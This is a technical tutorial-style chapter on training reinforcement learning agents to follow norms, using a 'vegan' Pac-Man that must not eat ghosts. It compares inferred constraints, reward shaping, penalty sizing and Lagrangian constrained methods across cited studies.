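### Switching between two policies

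The full IBM agent keeps both the constrained policy and the reward-maximising one, and a component called the orchestrator picks one for each move. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* gives several reasons for not relying on the constrained policy alone. For example, people who demonstrate restraint may not be good at scoring, and some parts of a task may be too dangerous or expensive to demonstrate. Neither reason mattered much in the experiment, since the demonstrator was already a strong player.

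The orchestrator is a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler has to learn which of several machines pays best while playing them, and in the contextual version gets some information before each pull. Here the machines are the two policies, and the information is Pac-Man's distance from the nearest scared ghost. For each policy, the bandit estimates the reward as a linear function of that distance and tracks the estimate's uncertainty. Before each move, it randomly draws a plausible reward for each policy and uses the policy with the higher draw, so it still occasionally tries a policy whose estimate is uncertain.

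After the move, the bandit receives the reward

λ [r_C + γV_C(s′)] + (1 − λ) [r_R + γV_R(s′)]

Here r_R is the reward from the game and r_C is the reward under the recovered weights. V_R(s′) and V_C(s′) are the two policies' expected future rewards from the new state s′. They are included because a step toward a scared ghost may do no immediate harm but still lead to eating it. The designer sets the mixing weight λ (lambda). At 0 the orchestrator always uses the reward-maximising policy, and at 1 it always uses the constrained one.

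For each of many values of λ, the team trained the orchestrator for 100 games and tested it for another 100. The agent ate many ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22, because somewhere between them the weighted penalty for eating a ghost exceeds the weighted points. A designer who would tolerate one ghost per game therefore could not get that result by adjusting λ.

At moderate values above the threshold, the agent plays for points until Pac-Man eats a power pellet, follows the constrained policy while any ghost is scared, and then returns to playing for points. The team liked this because an observer can tell which policy chose each move. They had considered adding the recovered reward to the score and training one policy on the sum, but that would have lost this transparency.

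The bandit's neat switching is less impressive than it looks, because the only information it had was the distance from a scared ghost. The authors say they restricted its information in this way to show the switching behaviour. The bandit also switches too late when Pac-Man eats a power pellet and a ghost in the same step, because the reward-maximising policy chooses that move.

### What the experiment took for granted

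The demonstrator had been trained with a penalty for eating ghosts, so someone had already written the rule that the IBM agent was supposed to learn. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a real application could not do this and would need human demonstrations. The random moves used in place of human error are also easier to learn from than real mistakes, because people make the same mistakes repeatedly. If a player ate every ghost that blocked a corridor, the four features could not represent that habit, and the program would learn a smaller penalty for eating any ghost.

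The choice of features helped the program even more. One of the four features was the number of ghosts eaten, so the program only had to learn the sign and size of that feature's weight, not discover that ghosts mattered. With only pellets, wins and losses as features, no weights could have expressed the rule. A designer who knows to count the ghosts eaten could almost as easily write the rule by hand.

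Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used ten human demonstrations and no hand-made features. A neural network called a discriminator learns to tell the people's moves from the agent's, and the agent receives a reward for moves that look human. A weight λ combines this reward with the main one, as in the IBM study. The test took place in a burning warehouse on a grid. The agent received the main reward for standing on a particular tile, while the people had ignored the tile and gone to pick up lost workers. With λ at 0.1, the agent learned to do both. But this norm is a duty to help, so the demonstrations show the required action. A prohibition is much harder to learn this way because its demonstrations only show people not doing something.

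### Forbidden or merely unprofitable

A player who never eats a ghost in a recording may think that eating ghosts is wrong, find them too much trouble to chase, or not have noticed that they are edible. The difference may not matter while the game stays the same. But if ghosts later become worth 2,000 points, an agent that inferred they weren't worth the trouble has a good reason to start eating them.

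More recordings of the same kind do not always help. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention the most extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data. A learning method can at best narrow the possibilities down to a set of rewards it can't tell apart. This is harmless if those rewards all have the same best policy in the current task, as with the two sets of weights in IBM's check, but their best policies may differ once the task changes. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), demonstrations from several tasks can reduce the ambiguity, and so can other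 kinds of evidence, such as the human feedback that developers use to train language models.

In Pac-Man, though, much of the ambiguity is unnecessary. The designer already knows how many points a ghost is worth, but the IBM team's method inferred all four weights without using that knowledge.

### Inferring a constraint from forgone points

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the main reward as known and looks for a constraint that explains why the demonstrator did not earn more of it. If a player keeps walking past scared ghosts that are a few steps away, it is hard to believe the ghosts were not worth the trouble, because each was worth 200 points and the player would have lost only a few points by going after it. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward has to be known because many combinations of rewards and constraints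 fit the same demonstrations. Even when the reward is known, researchers look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour.

Scobee and Sastry turned this argument into a calculation. They assume that the demonstrator plays an allowed game ξ with probability

P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z

where R(ξ) is the total reward of the game, β measures how single-mindedly the demonstrator pursues reward, and Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all allowed games. Forbidding something removes games from Z, which makes each remaining game more probable. So the best constraint is the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out any game that the demonstrator actually played.

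If β is 0.02 and the player can either finish a game normally or eat a ghost on the way for a net gain of 190 points, an unconstrained player would skip the ghost with probability 1/(1 + e^3.8), or about 2%. The probability of skipping it in all three of three recorded games would be about 1 in 95,000. If the option were instead a pointless detour that loses 100 points, an unconstrained player would skip it 88% of the time, and would skip it in all three games 68% of the time. The recordings contain neither ghost-eating nor detours, but the absence of ghost-eating is much stronger evidence of a prohibition because an unconstrained player would probably have skipped the detours anyway.

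The constraint that best fits a set of demonstrations would forbid everything the demonstrator never did. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one simple constraint at a time, choosing the one that rules out the most remaining probability, and stop when the next one barely improves the fit. They tested the method on 100 simulated journeys from the bottom-left to the bottom-right corner of a 9-by-9 grid. It found most of the hidden constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because a sensible traveller would not have made that move even if it were allowed. They also tested it on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. It located the obstacle but also marked three spots that were not part of it.

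Scobee and Sastry's method never selects a constraint that even one demonstration breaks. This limitation would have mattered in the IBM study, where the demonstrator moved at random 3% of the time. If the demonstrator accidentally ate a scared ghost even once in 100 games, the method could not have learned the vegan rule. Inverse reinforcement learning tolerates such slips because it works with averages.

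Later methods replace the list of candidate constraints with a neural network. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure as two nested loops. The inner loop trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint, and the outer loop adjusts the constraint to separate the situations the agent visits from those the demonstrator visits. In Pac-Man, the first agent would eat ghosts, the network would learn to mark ghost-eating as forbidden, and the next agent would have to score points in other ways. The drawback is that the agent has to commit violations during training so that the network can learn to recognize them.

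### Tests on simulated robots in 2026

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use simulated violations instead of real ones. Their program learns from the demonstrations how a robot moves, then randomly changes short stretches of the demonstrator's actions and predicts what would have happened over the next 24 steps. It keeps the variations that would have earned more than the demonstrator did and treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour.

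They prove that this is valid under ideal conditions. If a variation earned more and broke no constraint, the demonstrator could have done better by using it, so the demonstrator was not optimal. The proof requires an optimal demonstrator and perfect predictions, and the experiments had neither. Even so, when the researchers checked the selected variations against the hidden constraints, between 92% and 100% of them broke a constraint, depending on the robot.

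The experiments used five simulated walking robots, each with about 50,000 recorded steps of behaviour that respected the constraint. The main comparison was with ICSDICE, a 2024 method that was also given 200,000 steps of behaviour that might violate the constraint, to help it learn what the constraint was. The table gives the average number of steps that violated the constraint per 1,000-step test.

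| Robot and hidden constraint | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The two forward-speed tasks are the most like vegan Pac-Man, because the main reward directly rewards the robot for what the constraint limits. They produced the best and worst results of the five tasks. The phrase "without unsafe data" in the paper's title applies only to learning the constraint. To train the final policies, the researchers used the extra 200,000 steps for every method, after filtering out whatever the learned constraint marked as unsafe.

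When Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint only on the imagined violations, it rejected every recorded step on all five robots, and the half-cheetah earned about −3 points instead of 2,338. They needed a second signal from the demonstrations to show where acceptable behaviour ends. The method also depended on knowing the main reward. When they replaced that reward with a straightforward learned estimate, violations rose on every robot, from 15.3 to 89.4 for the ant with limited joint speeds.

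Pac-Man's ghosts move at random, which would add a difficulty. A route that would have earned 200 more points may have depended on a ghost happening to move within reach, and a player who passed it up may not have foreseen that. The comparison would have to use the points the player could reasonably have expected.

Human demonstrations are harder to learn from. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded people steering simulated robots by keyboard, 40 times for each of four tasks, without any violations. None of the agents trained on these recordings matched that on any task. VICRL, an established inverse constrained method, did very well when the constraint was a simple boundary, with an average safety cost of 5.5 against 409 for the unconstrained version of the same agent. But on a course with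 several hazards, its safety cost was 63, no better than the unconstrained agent's 57. Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method lowers the Q-values of states that look unlike the demonstrations, without trying to recover a constraint. It reduced the safety cost on that course to 34, from 49 for the ordinary agent it was built on, but earned less than half as much reward as the people did.

A designer can learn more from a few demonstrations by choosing where they start. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates this by picking start and goal positions where the demonstrator's route will reveal the most about the unknown constraint. For vegan Pac-Man, the designer could start the player two cells from a scared ghost, with no other ghost nearby and plenty of time left. If the player still turns away, the effort or risk of catching the ghost is unlikely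 to be the reason.

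## Changing the reward: shaping and penalties

Once a program can detect ghost-eating, the designer can subtract a penalty from the game score each time it happens and train the agent as usual. The method is the same whether the designer wrote the detection rule by hand or a program inferred it from recordings. Researchers call this reward shaping, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing the amount. One large family of added rewards cannot change the agent's best policy, however large the rewards are.

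### Potential-based shaping

Researchers first added rewards to help agents learn faster, and found that these could easily and unintentionally change what the agents learned. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To guide it, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. The bicycle now gains 2 points when it moves forward and still loses 1 when it moves back, so it gains a point each time it does both. Without discounting, it earns more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw much the same behaviour in a 1998 experiment. They rewarded an agent for riding toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

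Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this danger. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and each move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal. Without discounting, a step forward adds 3 points and a step back subtracts 3, so riding in circles earns nothing extra. The theorem guarantees that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for every potential and every finite Markov decision process.

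The proof takes a few lines. The correct Q-values of the original game, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

where E averages over the states s′ that may follow. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the extra reward F, so the equation becomes

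Q̂(s, a) = E[ r + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped game. That equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the correct Q-values there. Since Φ(s) depends on the state and not on the action, shaping moves all of a state's Q-values by the same amount and leaves their order alone. If the correct values next to a scared ghost are 70 for East and 60 for West, a potential of −200 turns them into 270 and 260, and the agent still goes east. (Without discounting, the proof also needs every game to end eventually, with a potential of zero at the end.)

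Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward that is not potential-based changes the best policy in at least one game. A designer who wants an agent that doesn't eat ghosts therefore has to use a reward that is not potential-based, but not every such reward will work. With a penalty of 5 points per ghost, for example, the best Pac-Man policy would still eat ghosts.

### A potential that counts ghosts

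Shaping can look like a penalty without being one. Suppose the designer tries to cancel the points for eating ghosts by setting the potential at −200 for each ghost eaten so far. There is no discounting, and Pac-Man eats two ghosts.

| Move | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats the first ghost | 0 | −200 | −200 |
| Eats the second ghost | −200 | −400 | −200 |
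| Any later move but the last | −400 | −400 | 0 |
| Last move of the game | −400 | 0 | +400 |

When Pac-Man eats two ghosts, the added rewards subtract 200 points for each, exactly what the ghost was worth, but give back all 400 on the last move. The added rewards sum to zero, as they do when Pac-Man eats no ghosts or four, so under the best policy it still eats every ghost it would have eaten before.

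Discounting spreads the offsetting reward over later moves but doesn't reduce its value. With γ at 0.9, eating the first ghost adds −180 to the reward. Each later move adds 20, because 0.9 × (−200) + 200 = 20, except the last, which adds 200. Discounted back to when the ghost was eaten, these later additions total exactly 180.

The agent gets the points back only if the potential is zero at the end. If the designer forgets this and leaves it at −400, the potential acts as an ordinary penalty of 200 per ghost. The mistake happens to help here, but it can also make an agent learn the wrong behavior. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with one decision and two endings. One ending gives a reward of 100 points and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The potentials outweigh the rewards, so the agent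 chooses the ending with no reward.

Potential-based shaping is still useful for its original purpose, faster learning. The ideal potential is the expected future reward of each state under the best policy. With it, the shaped Q-value of the best action is 0 and every worse action has a negative Q-value, so the agent hardly needs to look ahead. A designer who knew the ideal potential would not need to train an agent, but a rough guess can help. Klassen describes an agent that crosses a grid, losing a point for each step, where moves go as intended 80% of the time. A reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which estimates the total reward from the remaining steps. In Pac-Man, the designer might use the distance to the nearest pellet. The designer can safely combine such a potential with a penalty for eating ghosts, because the potential does not change how eating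 compares with abstaining under that penalty.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent that starts training with the potentials as its initial Q-values makes the same updates as one that starts from zero and receives the shaping rewards. The ghost-counting potential therefore acts as a low initial estimate of the value of any state in which Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost. It might reduce ghost-eating early in training, until the agent corrects the estimate through experience.

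### How large a penalty must be

A fixed penalty works differently because the agent never gets it back. Let p be the penalty for each ghost eaten. At some moment in the game, let A be the number of points the agent can expect to gain over the rest of the game by eating a ghost rather than leaving it alone, before any penalty. With the penalty, eating is worth A − p more than abstaining. The agent abstains only if

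p > A

A includes the ghost's 200 points and everything else that changes when Pac-Man eats. Consider two cases without discounting, where winning adds 500 points and losing subtracts 500, so each percentage point of risk lowers the expected score by 10 points. In the first, a scared ghost blocks the way, and going around it takes 4 more steps and raises the risk of losing the game by 5 percentage points. In the second, the ghost is some distance away, and chasing it takes 20 extra steps and raises the risk by the same amount.

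| Effect of eating | Ghost in the way | Ghost at a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Points for the ghost | +200 | +200 |
| Steps | +4 | −20 |
| Chance of winning | +50 | −50 |
| Advantage of eating, A | 254 | 130 |

With a penalty of 150, chasing a ghost loses the agent 20 points overall, but eating one that is in the way still gains 104. The agent stops hunting ghosts but still eats any that block it. A designer who tracked only the number of ghosts eaten would see it fall and might think the agent had partly learned the rule, when it has only given up the chases that now reduce its reward.

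Many designers would begin by removing the 200 points for eating a ghost from the score. This is the same as a penalty of 200, so it too stops the agent from chasing ghosts. But the agent still eats a ghost that is in its way, because doing so leaves it 54 points better off.

The threshold varies by situation, and the penalty has to exceed the highest one. The figure of 254 leaves out the pellets Pac-Man would miss by dying. If 40 remain, 5 percentage points of risk reduce the expected score by another 20 points, which raises the threshold to 274. The vegan rule applies only one penalty when Pac-Man eats both ghosts in one move, so a penalty below 400 would not deter that move.

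Delay also raises the threshold, because the agent discounts a penalty that comes after it eats the ghost. Suppose the detector reports a ghost 10 steps after Pac-Man ate it. With γ at 0.9, at the moment of the decision the penalty counts for only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its full size. The penalty needed for the ghost in the way rises from 254 to 254 / 0.349, or about 728. With γ at 0.99 it rises only to 281. If the designer applies the penalty only when the game ends, 100 steps after the ghost is eaten, the penalty would have to be about 9.6 million points for an agent with γ at 0.9.

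The threshold also mattered in a richer game. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, used Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools. In one of their tests, the agent must not kill harmless creatures such as cows, although they are easy food and an agent that kills one gains about 2.5 points on average. The agent can also grow plants for food, so it can obey without starving.

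| Penalty per kill | Episodes with at least one kill | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 37.1 |
| 1 | 76% | 35.3 |
| 10 | 1% | 31.8 |

With a penalty of 1 per kill, well below the average gain, most episodes still included a kill. The penalty did prevent some kills, presumably those worth least, as with the chase in Pac-Man. A penalty of 10 nearly ended the killing and lowered the return by about 5 points, or 14%. The heaviest penalties tested, up to 100 per kill, lowered the return only a little more, to about 31.

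Singh and colleagues also tried ending the episode at the first violation, in addition to the penalty of 10. The agent then loses all the reward it could still have earned, which is much more early in an episode than near the end. The return was about the same as with the penalty alone.

### Searching for the penalty in Pac-Man

No one can work out A by hand for every situation in Pac-Man. In their 2026 study, Neufeld and colleagues searched for a good penalty by running 100 trials for each set of rules. In each trial, they trained five agents with the same penalty, between 50 and 5,000, and had each agent play 1,000 games. A search program chose the next penalty based on earlier results.

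To compare the trials, they needed a single mark for each, and they used

average score / maximum score + b × (share of possible violations avoided)

with b set to 10. This formula contains a price of its own. The maximum score in their maze is 1,795 and Pac-Man can eat four ghosts, so sparing one more ghost per game improves the mark by 10/4 = 2.5, as much as an extra 2.5 × 1,795 ≈ 4,490 points of score. If training always found the best policy and the agent did not discount, the designer could set the penalty at 4,490 and skip the search. The search is worth having because real training is imperfect, and a penalty that is right on paper may produce a badly trained agent. But the designer still has to decide how many points a ghost is worth, through the choice of b.

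As the penalty rose, the number of ghosts eaten and the score both fell, then levelled off. A penalty of 1,637 gave the best result, but the exact figure matters little because results vary so little in this range. The 1,000 points that the IBM team deducted to train its demonstrator fall in the same range.

Neufeld and colleagues then trained 20 new agents with the chosen penalty and tested each over 10,000 games. Retesting matters because the best result from 100 trials is probably due partly to luck. The table compares these agents with agents trained on the score alone. The third row shows the score after subtracting 200 points for each ghost eaten.

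| Average per game | DQN, score only | DQN, vegan | PPO, score only | PPO, vegan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosts eaten | 3.71 | 0.0089 | 3.64 | 0.0048 |
| Score | 1,490 | 869 | 1,498 | 839 |
| Score without ghost points | 748 | 867 | 770 | 838 |
| Games won | 84% | 93% | 85% | 89% |

The vegan DQN agents ate about one ghost in every 112 games. They gave up 741 ghost points, but the rest of their score rose by about 119, so their total fell by 621. The total alone makes them look like much weaker players. Most of the 119-point rise comes from winning more often, since a win rate 8.9 percentage points higher is worth 89 points. The remaining 30 or so must come from eating more pellets or taking fewer steps. PPO agents show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a rise of 68 points in their non-ghost score.

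Agents that avoid eating ghosts probably win more often because an eaten ghost returns to the maze, dangerous again, before the 40 harmless moves have run out. Agents trained on the score still ate ghosts because doing so earned far more points than the lost games forfeited. A designer who cares mainly about winning therefore loses nothing here by forbidding ghost-eating.

The vegan DQN agents also trained for fewer steps, 2.5 million compared with 20 million for DQN agents trained on the score alone. When given screen images instead of a list of features, vegan DQN agents ate even fewer ghosts, 0.0009 per game, and won 88% of their games.

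The search required training 500 agents for the vegan rule alone, each for 2.5 million steps. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, so the 500 agents take roughly 310 hours. Even so, five agents per trial may be too few to rank penalties reliably. For the "hungry" and vegetarian rules together, DQN agents with an alternative set of penalties broke both rules less often than those with the chosen set. They missed the deadline in 8% of games rather than 17%, and ate 0.05 forbidden ghosts per game rather than 0.21.

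### Penalties that are too large

Neufeld and colleagues warn against choosing an enormous penalty, even though a larger one does little harm on the plateau. They give the example of a self-driving car for which avoiding collisions outranks everything else. Because leaving the garage always carries some chance of a collision, the car stays in the garage.

The same thing happens with a finite penalty when the violation is a risk and not a certainty. What counts then is the number of points the agent gives up for each expected violation it avoids:

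threshold = (score given up) / (expected violations avoided)

If a trip earns a self-driving car 10 points and carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the car will make the trip unless the collision penalty exceeds 10 million points. The penalty needed to eliminate the last small risk is usually far higher than the one that stops deliberate violations, and raising it that far makes the agent less useful.

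In Pac-Man this trade-off is fairly mild. At a penalty of 1,637, the 0.0089 ghosts that the vegan DQN agent still eats per game lower its reward by an average of about 15 points, less than the value of two pellets. Any change in play that loses more than that would lower its total reward. The surest way to stop eating ghosts would be to leave the power pellets alone, so that ghosts never become edible. If doing without those safe moves lowered the chance of winning by 3 percentage points, equivalent to 30 points, the agent would do it only at a penalty above 30 / 0.0089, or about 3,400. The designer would have to decide whether preventing one eaten ghost in 112 games justifies this.

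The merchant from the earlier experiments can reach the market only by passing through a dangerous area. When *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* gave it a single rule, against entering dangerous areas, it obeyed by circling near its house until time ran out, and so sold nothing. When a second rule required it to reach the market before sunset, it went through the first dangerous area and around the second.

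Two heavy penalties that conflict can have the same paralysing effect. Under "hungry" and the vegan rule together, any game that passes 100 points incurs at least one penalty, either for eating a ghost or for missing the deadline. Suppose each penalty is 2,000 points. The best possible game in the small maze with one ghost eaten scores 1,195, or −805 after the penalty. Getting caught straight away loses only about 500 points. An agent that maximises this reward should therefore lose on purpose, or wander without eating.

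This may be why the DQN agents trained on these two rules won only 18% of their games, though the size of the penalties may not be the cause. PPO agents with the same penalties won 82% and scored 909, eating one ghost in most games and missing the deadline in under 4%. The search had tuned the penalties for PPO, which had learned the conflicting rules better in earlier tests. When the designers also permitted eating blue ghosts and tuned the penalties again, DQN won 89% of its games, because eating a blue ghost now satisfied both rules. So a penalty that suits one learning algorithm can work badly with another, and a designer who changes the algorithm should test the penalty again.

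Large penalties also make agents avoid things that resemble the forbidden one. If eating a ghost earns 200 points and the penalty for eating a forbidden one is 1,637, an agent unsure of a ghost's colour should eat it only if the chance that it is forbidden is below 200 / 1,637, or about 12%. In the vegetarian version, the PPO agents ate only 0.73 of the permitted blue ghosts per game, while the DQN agents ate 1.90 of a possible two. The PPO agents' average score of 963 was closer to that of a vegan agent than to the DQN agents' 1,214. Neufeld and colleagues think that PPO had more trouble using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart.

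### Finding the smallest sufficient penalty

A designer who wants to avoid both kinds of error would like to know whether any penalty works and, if so, the smallest that does. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proves that such a penalty exists if the environment is finite and some policy fully meets the ethical objective. That objective is to commit as few violations as possible and, where the designer also rewards good deeds, to do as much good as possible. Once the weight on the ethical rewards exceeds a certain finite value, every policy that maximises the total reward meets the objective and earns as much main reward as it can while doing so.

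The proof rules out bad policies one at a time. A finite environment has finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Any such policy that commits more violations than necessary can earn only a limited amount more main reward than the best compliant policy. Each extra violation subtracts p from its total reward, so a large enough p makes it worse overall. Because there are finitely many such policies, the largest p needed for any of them is finite and works for all of them.

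For a single rule such as vegan Pac-Man, the second condition always holds, since some policy must commit the fewest violations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses the theorem in this simpler form, with one function that counts all violations. The condition can fail with several rules. For example, no policy minimises violations of "hungry" and of the vegan rule at the same time, so the designer first has to decide which rule matters more.

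The theorem can also fail when the environment is not finite. For example, a car that can drive at any speed v might earn v points and have kv² expected collisions. With a penalty of p per collision, its expected total is v − pkv², which is highest at v = 1/(2pk). A larger penalty lowers the best speed but never to zero, so no finite penalty eliminates the risk of collision. Even in a finite game, the theorem describes only the best policies. A neural network that has learned a good but suboptimal policy may still eat ghosts when the penalty is large enough in theory.

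Researchers compute the smallest penalty with convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan introduced in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* as an extension of value iteration. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly sets each state's value to the best total of immediate reward and discounted future value. The extended version tracks score and violations separately. For each state, it stores every combination of the two that would be best at some penalty and discards the rest.

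Suppose a game offers both ghosts from the earlier example, one in the way and one at a distance, and that neither choice affects the other.

| Policy | Extra score | Ghosts eaten | Best when the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat both | 384 | 2 | below 130 |
| Eat only the ghost in the way | 254 | 1 | 130 to 254 |
| Eat only the distant ghost | 130 | 1 | never |
| Eat neither | 0 | 0 | above 254 |

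The algorithm discards the third policy, which is never best because another scores more with the same number of violations. The other three make up the convex hull. Each policy's total, plotted against the penalty, is a straight line that falls faster the more ghosts the policy eats, and the hull consists of the lines that are highest at some penalty. The last crossing gives the smallest sufficient penalty, 254. At exactly that value the agent is indifferent between the two policies whose lines cross, so the designer adds a small margin.

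Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar ran the full procedure on a small game about litter. An agent on its way to a goal finds rubbish blocking the path. It can throw the rubbish at another agent, push it out of the way, or take it to a bin. It earns 20 points at the goal and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. Separate ethical rewards give −10 for hitting the other agent and +10 for using the bin, and a single weight w multiplies both. From the start, the discounted values are:

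| Policy | Main reward | Norms | Good deeds | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Push it aside | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The first boundary is where 4.67 − 10w equals 2.27, and the second is where 2.27 equals 0.59 + 2.4w. With w at 0.71, an ordinary Q-learning agent learned to take the rubbish to the bin. Stopping the agent from hitting anyone took a weight of 0.24, or a penalty of 2.4 points for hitting someone. Getting it to go out of its way to help took nearly three times that weight.

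When there are several rules, each has its own penalty. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, the designer ranks the rules. The method then selects the policy on the hull that respects the ranking and uses linear programming to find the smallest total of penalties that makes this policy the best. For the merchant, the method gave a penalty of 15.5 for failing to reach the market before sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, although the sunset rule ranked higher. The merchant is also paid for its goods at the market, so the main reward probably already provided most of the incentive to get there before sunset. The size of a penalty reflects how strong the temptation to break the rule is, so a designer who set penalties by the seriousness of each offence could easily give the larger penalty to the wrong rule.

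The paper also computed the minimum penalties for the earlier pair of rules about dangerous areas and handing over goods. These were 2.9 and 67.7, so the penalties of 5 and 120 set by trial and error were each about three quarters too high. Because the agent keeps separate Q-values for each rule, the designer can also suspend a rule by setting its penalty to zero, and restore it later, without recomputing the hull. In one test, a permission to take wood came into force after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree without touching it and took wood from the second.

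The drawback is the amount of computation required. The hull can contain as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to every state. With 5 actions and 10 states, that is almost 10 million policies, and each rule's automaton adds more states. For the merchant's first two rules, the computation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, on a map of a few dozen squares. The 55 pellets in the small Pac-Man maze can form about 36 million billion patterns, even without counting the ghosts' positions. Neufeld and colleagues therefore used a search to find the penalties in 2026. When they tested the search on the merchant, it found different penalties from the exact method because it does not look for the smallest ones, but the merchant learned the same policy.

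Researchers are still developing the exact method for small problems. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extended it to several ranked values and tested it on a simulated self-driving car that has to balance safety, comfort and reaching its destination. The car learned to drive differently depending on how the designers ranked the three.

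## Setting a limit on violations

A designer who sets a penalty for eating a ghost must train the agent to see how many ghosts it eats under that penalty. The designer can instead set a limit on the number of ghosts eaten, which researchers call a constraint, and let the training program find the penalty. The vegan rule is the constraint with a limit of zero.

### Score and violations as separate totals

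A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step, and a limit on the expected total cost, to the ordinary model of states, actions and rewards. In Pac-Man, the cost is 1 when Pac-Man eats a ghost and 0 otherwise. Let J_R(π) be the expected score of policy π, J_C(π) the expected number of ghosts it eats, and d the limit. The task, in the form that Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give it, is to

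maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

If there are several rules, each has its own cost and limit. Violations within the limit carry no penalty, so an agent that may eat one ghost per game gains nothing by eating fewer.

The formal definition discounts violations as well as rewards. With γ at 0.99, a ghost eaten on the 50th move counts as only 0.6 of a ghost, so a limit of one discounted ghost allows the agent to eat more than one real ghost. In practice, programs usually compare the limit with the plain count of ghosts eaten per game.

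### Turning the limit into a price

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so the limit has to become part of that number. The standard way is to form the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ [J_C(π) − d]

where λ, the multiplier, is zero or more. Imagine an opponent who sees the agent's policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy eats more than d ghosts, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the policy keeps to the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, and the opponent does best by making the second term vanish, which leaves just the score. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the highest-scoring one that respects the limit.

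If the opponent chooses first, λ is fixed and λd is a constant. The agent then has an ordinary learning problem, which is to maximise J_R(π) − λJ_C(π), the score with a penalty of λ per ghost eaten. Changing the order of the choices can in general change the answer, but Spoor and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Paternain and others that it does not in constrained reinforcement learning.

The training loop alternates between the two choices:

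1. Play a batch of games with the current policy and count the average number of ghosts eaten.
2. Improve the policy with PPO or another method, using the score minus λ per ghost.
3. Set λ to λ + η × (average ghosts − d), or to 0 if the result is negative.
4. Repeat.

The multiplier rises while the agent eats more ghosts than the limit allows and falls while it eats fewer. The step size η (eta) determines how fast the multiplier changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

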